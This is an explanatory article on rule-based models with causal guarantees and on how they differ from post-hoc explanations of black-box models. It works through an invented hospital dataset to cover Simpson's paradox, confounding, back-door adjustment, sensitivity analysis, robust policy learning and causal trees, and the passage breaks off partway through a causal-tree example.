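# Rule-Based Models with Causal Guarantees, and How They Differ from Post-Hoc Explanations

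## Basic terms: causal effects, rule-based models and post-hoc explanations

A rule-based model, such as a decision tree or a short list of rules, consists entirely of if-then conditions. Hospitals, courts and lenders use predictive models to help decide whom to treat, release or lend to. *Learning Interpretable Models with Causal Guarantees* (Kim and Bastani, 2019) argues that experts should be able to read and check such models, and that the models should predict what an action would change, not just what usually happens alongside it. A causal guarantee addresses the second requirement. It is a proved statement that, under listed assumptions, bounds a model's error about effects or determines its answers to what-if questions.

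Many practitioners keep a complicated model and run a separate procedure afterwards to describe its behavior in readable terms, rather than fitting a rule-based model. Both approaches can produce the same statement, such as "for severe cases the drug raises the chance of recovery", but the evidence for that statement differs considerably.

### An invented hospital

Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients with the same illness, 100 mild cases and 100 severe. The doctors gave a new drug mostly to patients who seemed to need it, so 20 of the mild cases and 80 of the severe ones received it.

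| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | +10 points |
| Severe cases | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | +10 points |
| All patients | 50 of 100 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | −20 points |

The drug helps by 10 points within each group, but the bottom row alone makes it look harmful. Severe patients do badly with or without the drug, and they make up 80% of the treated but only 20% of the untreated, so the bottom row mostly compares severe cases with mild ones.

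Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) includes real data from 1986 on two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 patients (78%) and a small puncture in 289 of 350 (83%). But open surgery had the higher success rate both for smaller stones (93% to 87%) and for larger ones (73% to 69%). Surgeons used open surgery on 77% of patients with larger stones but only 24% of those with smaller stones. Stone size is a confounder here, like severity in the invented hospital, because it influences both which treatment patients get and how they fare. Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research*, attribute the reversal to an overlooked confounder that is unevenly distributed across the groups.

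A model trained on the hospital's records without the severity column would learn the bottom row. Kim and Bastani give this as the standard danger of learning from records instead of experiments: sicker patients are more likely to get drugs, so a model may wrongly conclude that drugs do not work.

### Potential outcomes and the effect of the drug

Statisticians define a drug's effect on a patient using two potential outcomes. $Y(1)$ is the patient's outcome with the drug and $Y(0)$ is the same patient's outcome without it, where 1 means recovery and 0 means no recovery. The treatment effect for that patient is $Y(1) - Y(0)$. The hospital can observe only one of the two outcomes. Withholding the drug this week and giving it next week does not reveal both, because the illness may have cleared up by itself in the meantime. Ding's textbook treats the same person at two times as two separate units.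 The notation also assumes that one patient's treatment does not affect other patients' outcomes, which would be false for a flu vaccine, and that "the drug" refers to a single treatment rather than several different doses.

Since individual effects are out of reach, researchers estimate averages. The average treatment effect is $E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$ over the whole population. The conditional effect, or CATE, is the average among people who share the recorded characteristics $x$:

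$$\tau(x) = E[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x\,].$$

In the hospital example, $x$ is "mild" or "severe", and $\tau(x)$ is 0.10 for both, so the average effect is also 0.10. Because the average effect is always a weighted mean of the group effects, true effects cannot reverse when the groups are combined, the way raw recovery rates can.

Some papers, including Kim and Bastani's, call $\tau(x)$ the *individual* treatment effect. That name is a bit misleading, because patients with the same $x$ can respond differently. A ten-point gain among mild cases could mean that the drug rescued 10 of every 100 patients and harmed none, or that it rescued 15 and harmed 5. We cannot distinguish these cases from recovery rates alone.

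The distance between the raw −20 and the true +10 has an exact form. Writing $T = 1$ for treated patients and $T = 0$ for untreated ones,

$$E[Y \mid T{=}1] - E[Y \mid T{=}0] = \underbrace{E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid T{=}1]}_{\text{effect on the treated}} + \underbrace{E[Y(0) \mid T{=}1] - E[Y(0) \mid T{=}0]}_{\text{selection bias}}.$$

Without the drug, the treated group would have recovered at a rate of 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%, against 70% for the untreated group. This bias of −30 points, added to the true effect of 10 points, gives the observed difference of −20 points. Random assignment would remove the bias because it makes the two groups alike on average. An analyst who has only records can instead compare patients within each severity group, then weight the groups by their share of the whole population. If everyone took the drug, half the patients would recover at a rate of 90% and half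 at 40%, or 65% overall, which is the correct 10 points higher than the 55% who would recover if nobody took it.

That calculation gives the effect of the drug only under two assumptions. One is no unmeasured confounding: among people with the same recorded characteristics, who got the treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared. In symbols,

$$(Y(0), Y(1)) \perp T \mid X.$$

The assumption is also called ignorability, unconfoundedness or selection on observables. In the hospital example, it requires the 80 severe patients who took the drug to resemble the 20 who did not in everything else that affects recovery. Suppose doctors withheld the drug from severe patients who were too frail to tolerate it, and nobody recorded frailty. Then the 30% recovery rate among the untreated partly reflects frailty, and the 10-point difference overstates the drug's benefit. Recording the same variables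 for more patients would not reveal the mistake. Ding's textbook and *Generalization Bounds and Representation Learning for Estimation of Potential Outcomes* (Johansson et al., 2020) both call the assumption fundamentally untestable.

The other assumption, overlap, is that every kind of person had some chance of getting the treatment and some chance of not getting it:

$$0 < P(T = 1 \mid X = x) < 1 \quad \text{for every } x.$$

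The hospital satisfies overlap because mild cases have a 20% chance of treatment and severe ones have an 80% chance. If the doctors had treated all 100 severe cases, there would be no untreated severe cases to provide the 30% figure, and so nothing to compare the 40% with. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) also counts nearly deterministic treatment as a violation. Recording more about each patient makes a hidden confounder less likely, but, as Johansson and colleagues note, it makes overlap harder to satisfy and check.

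To score a model's estimate $\hat\tau(x)$ of the conditional effect, researchers often use the mean squared effect error:

$$\epsilon_{\text{PEHE}}(\hat\tau) = \int \left(\hat\tau(x) - \tau(x)\right)^2 p(x)\, dx,$$

where $p(x)$ is the distribution of characteristics in the population. The abbreviation stands for "precision in estimation of heterogeneous effect", an odd name for a quantity that grows as the estimates get worse. A model that learned the hospital's bottom row would predict −0.20 for everyone, miss by 0.30 in both groups, and score 0.09. A model that got the mild cases right but predicted no effect for severe ones would score 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. For real patients nobody can do this sum, since $\tau(x)$ depends on outcomes that nobody saw. This is where a proof becomes useful: under the two assumptions Kim and Bastani derive an upper bound on the error, for readable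 models that they train to imitate a black box.

### Trees, lists and sets of rules

The hospital's recovery rates fit into a decision tree with two levels:

```
Is the case severe?
  no  -> Drug given?   yes: 90% recover    no: 80% recover
  yes -> Drug given?   yes: 40% recover    no: 30% recover
```

To read off the drug's effect, a doctor finds the two leaves for the patient's severity, one with the drug and one without, and subtracts one percentage from the other. Each patient ends in exactly one leaf, and the path to it is a complete rule, such as "IF severe AND drug THEN 40%", that can be understood without the rest of the tree. The leaves do not overlap, so the tree needs no scheme for settling votes between rules, and its depth limits the length of any rule. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) counts both as advantages of trees.

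A rule list holds the same information in an order. The reader starts at the top and stops at the first line that applies.

```
IF mild AND drug   THEN 90% recover
ELSE IF mild       THEN 80% recover
ELSE IF drug       THEN 40% recover
ELSE                    30% recover
```

The lines are short, and a reader whose patient matches an early one can ignore the rest. But "drug, therefore 40%" is false by itself, since half of all treated patients recovered. It holds only for patients who matched none of the earlier lines, and in a long list the reader has to keep many such exclusions in mind. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, consider the readability of lists harder to justify for a related reason: finding a minimal set of facts that guarantees a list's prediction is NP-hard, and a person generally can't do it by hand.

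In a rule set the order does not matter.

```
IF severe    THEN does not recover
IF no drug   THEN recovers
OTHERWISE         recovers
```

Here a reader can check each rule against the records separately. "Severe, therefore no recovery" is right for 62 of the 100 severe cases, and "no drug, therefore recovery" for 70 of the 100 untreated ones. The default at the end covers the treated mild cases. Because the rules apply independently, they can conflict. The 20 severe patients without the drug satisfy both conditions and get opposite predictions, so the model needs a way to break ties. Siala and colleagues call this negative overlap, and they found that widely used rule-learning tools produce rule sets with this or related defects. Methods such as RuleFit produce an answer by adding up numerical weights from all the rules a patient triggers, but according to *Explainable Machine Learning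 in Healthcare* (2026), that answer is harder to trace than a path through a tree.

Rules in a set cannot conflict when they all have the same conclusion. Chiu (2025), in *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects*, uses such sets to identify the people a treatment helps most, in the form "IF (A AND B) OR (C) THEN treat". He measures complexity by the total number of conditions in all the rules, and argues that sets are more compact than trees. For example, two rules with three conditions each, two of them shared, need a tree of depth four, and a search that allows that depth also allows trees with up to 16 leaves.

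A model made of rules can still be unreadable. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of the boundary $y = x$ in a plane. The boundary is simple to state, but a decision tree has to approximate it with a staircase of if-then-else conditions that is about as informative to a person as the weights of a neural network. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, suggest testing whether a person can find a correct and irreducible answer to "why this prediction?" without running any analysis. The hospital's tree passes this test easily, but a tree with several hundred leaves may not.

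### Black boxes and explanations after the fact

A black box is a model whose computation is too complex for a person to follow, such as a neural network or a large forest of trees. A post-hoc explanation describes a model's behaviour and is produced by a separate procedure after training. One common kind is the surrogate, a simple model fitted to the black box's outputs while the black box stays in use. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Karami and colleagues, 2020) describes both decision trees extracted from whole neural networks and the method LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case. Explanations are usually judged by their fidelity, which measures how closely they agree with the model, not how well they describe the patients.

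### True of the world or true of the model

Suppose the hospital trains a neural network on its records without the severity column, then fits a surrogate to the network. The surrogate will be "IF drug THEN 50% recover, ELSE 70%". This rule describes the network perfectly, but if it is read as a causal claim, it implies that the drug lowers the recovery rate by 20 points, when the drug actually raises it by 10.

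A rule can be true of the world without being true of the model, and vice versa, so proving one does not prove the other. Checking a rule against the world requires comparing it with how patients would fare under both treatments, while checking it against the model requires only the model.

A rule-based model computes its predictions with the rules themselves, so no separate description can misreport the computation. The rules may still be wrong about the world. The hospital could skip the neural network and fit "IF drug THEN 50%, ELSE 70%" straight to the records, but this model would be just as wrong about the drug, despite being easy to read. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that returns a rule list and a proof that the list is optimal on the training data, under a score that penalises complexity.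 Because the hospital's records omit severity, such a proof would only establish that the list is the best summary of a misleading pattern.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) similarly distinguishes two uses of explanations. An applicant refused a loan wants to know what the bank's model relied on, while a biologist looking for the genes behind a leukaemia patient's response to a drug cares little about which model was used. The answers can differ. When Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years without giving it body mass index, one way of assigning credit gave the index none because the model never used it, and another gave it some because it correlates with measurements the model did use. Even so, something can be entirely true to the data, as the hospital's bottom row is, without being true of the world in the sense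 needed here.

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, also insist on separating the two aims, which they call model audit and scientific inference. An auditor distrusts the model and checks it against known facts or norms, while a scientist trusts it enough to learn from it. They add that the scientist learns only about associations without further assumptions.

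Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that the gap remains even when the model predicts perfectly and the explanation is perfectly faithful, because neither check uses the structure of the phenomenon as an input. The hospital's network illustrates this. Its 50% and 70% match the observed rates exactly, and will continue to match them as long as the mix of patients and the doctors' habits stay the same. The surrogate also matches the network exactly, but neither match shows that the drug helps.

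Oh and Jin accept that such an explanation can suggest a hypothesis worth testing if it has outside support, such as established theory or an intervention on the phenomenon itself. The assumption of no unmeasured confounding is an outside premise of this kind. Anyone who relies on it for a causal guarantee needs to defend it using knowledge of how the doctors actually chose whom to treat.

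## Stating the causal claim and checking whether the data can support it

### Readings of "if A then Y"

A doctor can read "IF A THEN Y" as a forecast, as a description of who benefits from some treatment, or as a claim that making A happen will change Y. These readings lead to different numbers on the invented hospital's records.

As a forecast, the rule gives $P(Y \mid A)$, the share of cases with A that also had Y. Half of the treated patients recovered, so "IF drug THEN 50% recover" is a correct forecast. That is enough for planning next month's beds, as long as the doctors keep prescribing in the same way. Most rule-mining methods score rules by such associations, according to *Discovering Reliable Causal Rules* (Budhathoki, Boley and Vreeken, 2020).

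The rule "IF severe THEN the drug adds 10 points" describes who benefits. Its condition picks out a group of patients, and the only action is giving the drug, which is the same for every group. Severity doesn't have to be why the drug works well or badly in a group, since it may only be correlated with the real reason. Chiu's subgroup rules have this form.

Judea Pearl writes claims about actions as $P(Y \mid do(A))$, the distribution of Y after someone sets A and changes nothing else. In the hospital example, $P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{drug})$ is 50%, but $P(\text{recovery} \mid do(\text{drug}))$ is 65%, calculated by weighting the severity groups by their share of all patients. One rule can also mix the two readings. In "IF severe AND drug THEN 40% recover", severity selects patients and the drug is something a doctor can change, but a tree or list uses the same notation for both.

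### Causes and interventions in logic programs

Logic programming, a family of languages in which a program is a set of rules, offers a more literal causal reading. Each rule has a head and a body, written `head <- body`, and Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2025), in *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge*, interpret it as "the body causes the head". Their example is a road beside a sprinkler that a weather sensor controls:

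```
rain      <- cloudy
sprinkler <- not cloudy
wet       <- rain
wet       <- sprinkler
dangerous <- wet
```

No rule has "cloudy" as its head, so the program treats the weather as an outside premise that may be true or false. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the sky is clear, but someone who switches it on by hand can't. To compute the result of switching it on, one deletes every rule whose head is "sprinkler", which cuts the link from the weather to the sprinkler, then adds "sprinkler" as a fact and works out the consequences again. The road is now wet in any weather, and "cloudy" may still be true or false. To force the sprinkler off, one deletes the same rules and adds nothing, since a statement without support counts as false.

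Loops cause trouble. Suppose a fire in either of two neighbouring houses spreads to the other:

```
fire1 <- starts1      fire2 <- starts2
fire1 <- fire2        fire2 <- fire1
```

If no fire starts in either house, neither should burn. Under a simple test, a statement is true exactly when the body of one of its rules is true. But "both burn" also passes this test, because each fire has the other as its cause. A program that allowed this answer would predict fires that nothing started. Rückschloß and Weitkämper therefore use the stable model semantics, an established way of interpreting logic programs that rejects any set of true statements whose only support comes from within the set. They prove that the remaining answers are exactly those in which every true statement has a chain of causes leading back to outside premises.

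Loops that pass through a "not" can fail in another way. In one of their examples, pests survive hot weather and stay in the field if the farmer applies no toxin, and a farmer who isn't ecological applies toxin if there are pests. The program has no consistent answer when the weather is hot and the farmer isn't ecological, so a reasoner would conclude that such a farmer never gets hot weather. The authors prove that in programs without such loops, called stratified programs, an intervention changes only what lies downstream of it.

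*How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2026), a sequel with the same main title, extends the approach to rules with probabilities. In its example, Anna hears the doorbell with probability 2/3 and Kilian with probability 3/4, and each answers it if the other doesn't. If both hear it, either may answer, and an established semantics splits the probability equally among the possible outcomes. Anna then answers with probability 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12. Suppose that whenever Anna answers, one of two visitors, Martina or Lukas, eats a chocolate bar. Anna now answers in two of the three outcomes in which both hear the bell, so her probability rises to 1/2. If Martina decides to eat no chocolate, it drops back to 5/12, so her decision changes the probability that Anna answers the door. The paper's own semantics settles causes before effects and gives 5/12 in both cases.

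All of this assumes that each rule is causal. If someone puts a rule mined from confounded records into such a program, its answers to what-if questions will be consistent but wrong.

### When records can support a claim about actions

To find out whether records can support a causal rule, analysts draw a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects. The hospital's graph has arrows from severity to the drug, from severity to recovery, and from the drug to recovery. The path drug ← severity → recovery starts with an arrow *into* the drug, so it carries an association that isn't an effect of the drug. Budhathoki and colleagues call this a spurious path. A set of control variables $Z$ satisfies the back-door criterion if it blocks every such path and contains nothing that the action affects. Then

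$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\, P(z),$$

which is the weighting that gave 65% for the hospital.

Controlling for a variable usually blocks the paths that run through it, as controlling for severity does here. The exception is a collider, a variable that two arrows on the path point into. A collider already blocks the path, and controlling for it (or for one of its effects) opens the path. Suppose the hospital runs a home-visit scheme for patients who live far away or are frail. Distance affects who gets the drug, and frailty affects recovery. Patients in the scheme who live nearby must be frail, so distance and frailty are associated within the scheme. Comparing only those patients therefore creates an association between the drug and recovery that the drug didn't cause. Controlling for every recorded variable can introduce bias in this way.

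The analysis must not control for effects of the action, because doing so can hide part of what the action does. If the drug works partly by lowering fever, comparing patients with equal fever after treatment hides that part of its benefit.

A rule-learning algorithm tries thousands of conditions, so it needs one set of controls that works for all of them. Budhathoki and colleagues divide the variables into the outcome, the actionable variables that rules may mention, and the controls. They call the input admissible if the graph has:

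- no arrow from the outcome to an actionable variable;
- no arrow from an actionable variable to a control;
- no arrow between two actionable variables;
- no arrow between an unobserved variable and an actionable variable.

Under these conditions, every direct cause of an actionable variable is a control. Any spurious path from the actionable variable therefore first passes through a control that isn't a collider on that path, so adjusting for that control blocks the path.

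The paper illustrates the choice of variables with smoking. Smoking causes tar deposits in the lungs, so smoking and tar can't both be actionable. If they were, the algorithm could propose a rule about tar alone and attribute to tar the harm that smoking causes in other ways. Smoking may also affect blood pressure, so it is unsafe to control for blood pressure.

This method introduces the ban on arrows between actionable variables, and the authors admit that it can be a strong assumption when there are many such variables. Their analysis of survival on the Titanic suggests that it is hard to satisfy. They drop passengers' titles because sex determines title, and they keep class but drop fare. But they keep both age and the number of parents, children, siblings and spouses aboard, although age surely influences whether someone travels with a parent or a spouse.

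The list also omits a case that the back-door criterion covers, an arrow from the outcome to a control. For example, patients who recover go home, so recovery affects length of hospital stay. If the drug affects recovery, it also affects length of stay, which therefore can't serve as a control. Analysts using the four conditions should also check that the outcome doesn't affect any control.

### Which action a condition names

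The condition in "IF dose at most 3 THEN recovers" covers several actions, since a doctor can satisfy it with a dose of 1, 2 or 3, and these may have different effects. $P(y \mid do(\text{dose} \le 3))$ is therefore not uniquely defined until someone specifies how to choose among the doses. "IF drug" does not have this problem, at least if there is only one dose.

Budhathoki and colleagues do this with a stochastic policy, which assigns a probability to each action that satisfies the condition. Their policy copies past practice: for patients with characteristics $z$, it picks each dose as often as such patients received it among those who satisfied the rule. In symbols, $Q_\sigma(do(x)) = p(x \mid \sigma, z)$, where $\sigma$ is the rule's condition. This choice also makes the mathematics simple. Averaging $p(y \mid x, z)$ over doses with these weights gives $p(y \mid \sigma, z)$, which one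 can read directly from the records. For admissible input, the effect of the rule is then

$$e(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_Z[\,p(y \mid \sigma, Z)\,] - \mathbb{E}_Z[\,p(y \mid \neg\sigma, Z)\,],$$

where $\neg\sigma$ means that the condition is false. The authors' search for rules maximises a cautious estimate of this quantity.

However, the effect depends on the prescribing habits in the data. Suppose doses of 1, 2 and 3 lead to recovery in 60%, 70% and 80% of otherwise identical patients. In a hospital where 10%, 20% and 70% of the patients on low doses get doses of 1, 2 and 3 respectively, "dose at most 3" leads to recovery in 76% of cases. In a hospital with the proportions reversed, the recovery rate is 64%. The drug works the same way in both hospitals, and the rule is worded the same. A doctor who reads the rule as permission to give any dose up to 3 therefore has no guarantee for the dose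 they choose.

### Trials, adjustment and instruments

Adjusting for recorded variables is one of three common ways to estimate $P(y \mid do(x))$, and each relies on a different assumption to make the comparison fair.

| Method | Why the comparison is fair | What would spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Chance decides who gets the drug | Patients who ignore their assignment or drop out |
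| Adjustment | The records include enough to block every spurious path | An unrecorded confounder, or groups in which almost everyone got the same treatment |
| Instrumental variable | Something unrelated to patients' prospects shifts who gets the drug | Another route from that something to recovery |

Even in a trial, confounding can return if patients don't comply or researchers lose track of them (Kallus and Zhou, 2018, *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*). *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) lists three assumptions for adjustment: no unmeasured confounding, strong overlap, and consistency. Strong overlap means that every patient's chance of each treatment stays at least a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. Consistency means that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the treatment the patient received.

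An instrumental variable can be used to estimate a treatment's effect even when confounders are missing from the records. Suppose patients see whichever of two doctors is on duty, and the doctor serves as the instrument. One gives the drug to 70% of patients and the other to 30%, and their patients recover at rates of 62% and 58%. If the rota is unrelated to who falls ill, both doctors see the same mix of patients. If the doctors also affect recovery only through how often they prescribe the drug, the 4-point gap in recovery comes from the 40-point gap in prescribing, and 4/40 gives an effect of 10 percentage points per treated patient. But if the doctor who prescribes more also gives better care in other ways, this estimate wrongly includes the benefit of that care.

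When the drug's effect varies between patients, the method needs a further assumption, for example that no patient would get the drug *only* from the more reluctant doctor. The method then estimates the average effect among patients whose treatment depends on which doctor is on duty. Nobody can tell exactly which patients these are, which is a problem if the rule will be used to decide whom to treat.

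Kallus and Zhou describe a case in which adjustment and a trial produced opposite results. Observational studies had suggested that hormone replacement therapy protects women from coronary heart disease. In the observational part of the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study, users had 40–50% fewer cases. In the parallel randomised trial, researchers stopped the hormone arm early because heart disease was dangerously more common in it. Prescriptions later fell by 80%. A common explanation is that women who chose the therapy also exercised more and ate better, which the records didn't capture.

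### Why records cannot rule out a hidden confounder

No statistical test could have detected those habits from the recorded variables alone, because the assumption concerns outcomes that nobody saw, namely those the untreated would have had with the treatment and those the treated would have had without it.

Suppose the drug in the 200-patient example does nothing, but an unrecorded factor, such as general fitness, raises the chance of recovery by 25 percentage points. Within both severity groups, 60% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients have this factor.

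| | Recovered, with the factor | Recovered, without it | Total on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, drug | 12 of 12 | 6 of 8 | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Mild, no drug | 16 of 16 | 48 of 64 | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Severe, drug | 24 of 48 | 8 of 32 | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Severe, no drug | 2 of 4 | 4 of 16 | 6 of 20 (30%) |

Mild cases with the factor always recover and those without it recover 75% of the time, whether or not they take the drug. For severe cases the rates are 50% and 25%. The last column is identical to the hospital's actual records, so the hospital would have the same data whether the drug adds 10 points or nothing.

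The arithmetic follows a formula in Arah (2026), in *Bounding the Risk Difference Bias Given Incomplete Parameters*. For a factor that is either present or absent, the bias in a difference between two rates is

$$\text{bias} = \underbrace{0.25}_{\text{factor's effect on recovery}} \times \underbrace{(0.60 - 0.20)}_{\text{gap in how common it is}} = 0.10,$$

which accounts for the whole 10-point effect. Here the factor's effect on recovery is the one among untreated patients, and the bias is relative to the drug's average effect on the treated.

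### How strong the hidden factor would have to be

With sensitivity analysis, doctors can discuss how strong a hidden factor would have to be to change the conclusion. Since a factor can't raise the recovery rate by more than 100 percentage points, it must be at least 10 points more common among the treated than the untreated to explain away a 10-point effect. If we know only that the factor's prevalence differs by 40 points between the groups, the bias could be anywhere from −40 to +40 points. Arah recommends such bounds only for rough calculations and warns that investigators can cheat by picking the narrowest bound that saves their result.

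*Sensitivity Analysis of Causal Treatment Effect Estimation for Clustered Observational Data* (2023) uses a stricter standard: a confounder explains away an effect once the confidence interval includes zero. The invented hospital's data fail this standard even without a confounder, because there are only 20 treated mild cases and the 95% interval for their effect runs from about −6 to +26 points. The calculations here treat the hospital's percentages as exact to keep sampling error separate from confounding.

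Epidemiologists often work with ratios instead of differences. The E-value, which *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains, is the smallest strength that a hidden factor needs if its link with treatment and its link with the outcome are equally strong. *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Meta-Analyses* (2017) gives the underlying bound, due to Ding and VanderWeele. If treated patients have the outcome $RR$ times as often as untreated ones, then

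$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR - 1)}.$$

For severe cases $RR$ is 40/30 and the E-value is 2.0. For mild cases $RR$ is 90/80 and the E-value is 1.5, so the finding for severe cases looks more robust. But if we count patients who did not recover, the E-values become about 1.6 for severe cases and 3.4 for mild ones, which reverses the order. The difference in recovery rates is the same for both groups. A claim that an effect is robust to confounding therefore means little unless it specifies the scale on which the effect is measured.

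The marginal sensitivity model, introduced by the statistician Zhiqiang Tan, limits how strongly a hidden factor can influence *treatment*. Its parameter $\Gamma$ (gamma) is the largest amount by which knowing the factor may multiply or divide a patient's odds of treatment:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{\text{odds of treatment given } x \text{ and the hidden factor}}{\text{odds of treatment given } x} \;\le\; \Gamma.$$

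$\Gamma = 1$ means there is no hidden confounding. In the table above, 20 mild cases got the drug and 80 did not, so the odds of getting it were 1 to 4. Among mild cases with the factor, the odds were 12 to 16, which is three times as high, so accounting for this factor requires $\Gamma = 3$.

A smaller $\Gamma$ is enough to erase the effect, however, because the model places no limit on how well the factor predicts recovery. The worst case is a factor that determines recovery. Suppose again that the drug does nothing, and that doctors could sense who was going to recover. Of the 18 mild cases who did not recover, 2 had the drug and 16 did not. Their odds of having the drug are half the usual odds for mild cases, so $\Gamma = 2$ is enough. Of the 38 severe cases who recovered, 32 had the drug and 6 did not, and $\Gamma = 4/3$ is enough.

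### Treatment policies that allow for hidden confounding

Kallus and Zhou use this model to choose a policy, a rule for deciding whom to treat. They compare each candidate policy with a baseline, such as treating nobody or following the current standard of care, and look for the one with the best worst-case result relative to that baseline.

Mild cases had a 20% chance of getting the drug, so the calculation gives each treated mild case a weight of 5, to stand for five mild cases. Hidden confounding makes the correct weight uncertain. If the ordinary weight is $W$, the correct weight under the model can be anywhere from $1 + (W-1)/\Gamma$ to $1 + \Gamma(W-1)$. For $W = 5$ and $\Gamma = 1.5$, that range is 3.67 to 7. For each candidate policy, the algorithm finds the weights within these ranges that give the worst estimated performance, then picks the policy whose worst estimate is best.

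The baseline scores zero when compared with itself, so if it is among the candidates, the chosen policy's worst-case estimate can't be worse than zero. Kallus and Zhou prove that, with high probability, the policy's true result is no worse than this estimate plus an error term that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ patients. So the policy does no harm relative to the baseline, up to that error, even though nobody has identified the drug's effect. The proof assumes that outcomes are bounded, that overlap holds, that the true confounding stays within $\Gamma$, and that the class of policies isn't too flexible. Decision trees of limited depth meet this last condition, so the guarantee is available for readable rules.

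*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) notes that without hidden confounding, the policy with the best worst-case outcome also has the best worst-case improvement over the baseline. When hidden confounding is possible, the choice of baseline can change which policy is selected, so a hospital that uses "treat nobody" as its baseline may end up with different rules from one that uses current practice.

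Hess and colleagues criticise the method for unstable optimisation and for bounds that aren't sharp, meaning that tighter ones would still be valid. For the mild cases at $\Gamma = 1.5$, the worst weights give a recovery rate of 82.5% both with and without the drug, so the method finds no assured benefit, even though a hidden factor needs $\Gamma = 2$ to erase the effect in this group. The bounds are too loose because the method rescales the weights after choosing them, which leaves the two treated patients who did not recover with a weight of 8.75, above the limit of 7. Hess and colleagues derive a formula for the sharp bound and minimise it directly, which avoids needlessly cautious policies.

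Kallus and Zhou tested their method on the hormone therapy data. They learned policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 in the trial. The outcome was partly artificial. It was systolic blood pressure minus a bonus for treatment, which represented the therapy's other benefits. With a moderate bonus, ordinary policies, learned by assuming no hidden confounding, did worse than treating nobody, while the robust policies did better for moderate values of $\Gamma$. With a large bonus, almost everyone benefited from treatment, and the robust policies did worse than the ordinary ones because they withheld it too often.

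The data can't reveal the right $\Gamma$, for the same reason they can't reveal a hidden confounder. Kallus and Zhou suggest leaving out each recorded variable in turn, measuring how much it shifts the odds of treatment, and asking whether an unrecorded variable could shift them as much. In the hormone data, most variables shifted the odds by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2. Kallus and Zhou estimated that a policy trained with $\Gamma = 1.14$ remained safe for confounding up to 1.2, whereas one trained with 1.05 could do considerable harm within that range. Age shifted the odds by a factor outside that range, so the guarantee would not cover an unrecorded variable as informative as age.

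## Growing a decision tree of treatment effects

The hospital's doctors already knew that mild and severe cases differ. But when a trial records fifty characteristics, nobody knows in advance which groups respond differently to the drug, so an algorithm has to search for them. *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Athey and Imbens, 2015) introduced the causal tree for this purpose. It is a decision tree in which each leaf contains an estimated treatment effect instead of a predicted outcome. The paper developed the method mainly for randomised trials, where randomisation removes confounding and the remaining errors come from noise and from how the algorithm grows the tree.

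### The splitting criterion

The effect estimate in a leaf $\ell$ is the average outcome of its treated patients minus the average outcome of its untreated ones:

$$\hat\tau(\ell) = \bar Y_{\text{treated}}(\ell) - \bar Y_{\text{untreated}}(\ell).$$

Choosing the leaves is harder. An ordinary regression tree picks the split that most reduces its error in predicting recorded outcomes. But no record contains a patient's treatment effect, so nobody can calculate the error of an effect estimate directly. Athey and Imbens get around this by rewriting the expected squared error. If the leaf estimates are unbiased, the tree with the smallest expected error is the one with the largest value of

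$$E\big[\tau(\ell)^2\big] - E\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat\tau(\ell))\big],$$

where both averages run over patients and $\tau(\ell)$ is the true average effect in a patient's leaf. The first term grows when the tree separates people with different effects, because spreading the leaf effects around a fixed overall average raises the mean of their squares. The second term is the noise in the leaf estimates. The data provide an estimate of each, which gives the score

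$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \hat\tau(\ell_i)^2 \;-\; \frac{2}{N}\sum_{\ell}\left(\frac{S^2_{\text{treated}}(\ell)}{p} + \frac{S^2_{\text{untreated}}(\ell)}{1-p}\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of patients used to grow the tree, $\ell_i$ is patient $i$'s leaf, $S^2$ is the variance of outcomes within a leaf, and $p$ is the share of patients treated. The penalty has a factor of 2 because noise inflates the squared estimates in the first term and will also affect the final estimates.

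The algorithm starts with everyone in one leaf, tries every yes/no question about every characteristic, and makes the split with the best score. It then does the same within each new leaf. This search is greedy, meaning it never reconsiders an earlier split, whereas some methods for policy trees search all shallow trees. Cross-validation then removes splits that do not improve the score on patients not used to build the tree.

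Suppose the hospital runs a trial with 800 patients and uses 400 of them to grow a tree. One candidate question is whether the patient is under 65.

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | +30 points |
| 65 and over | 55 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 0 |
| All patients | 135 of 200 | 105 of 200 | +15 points |

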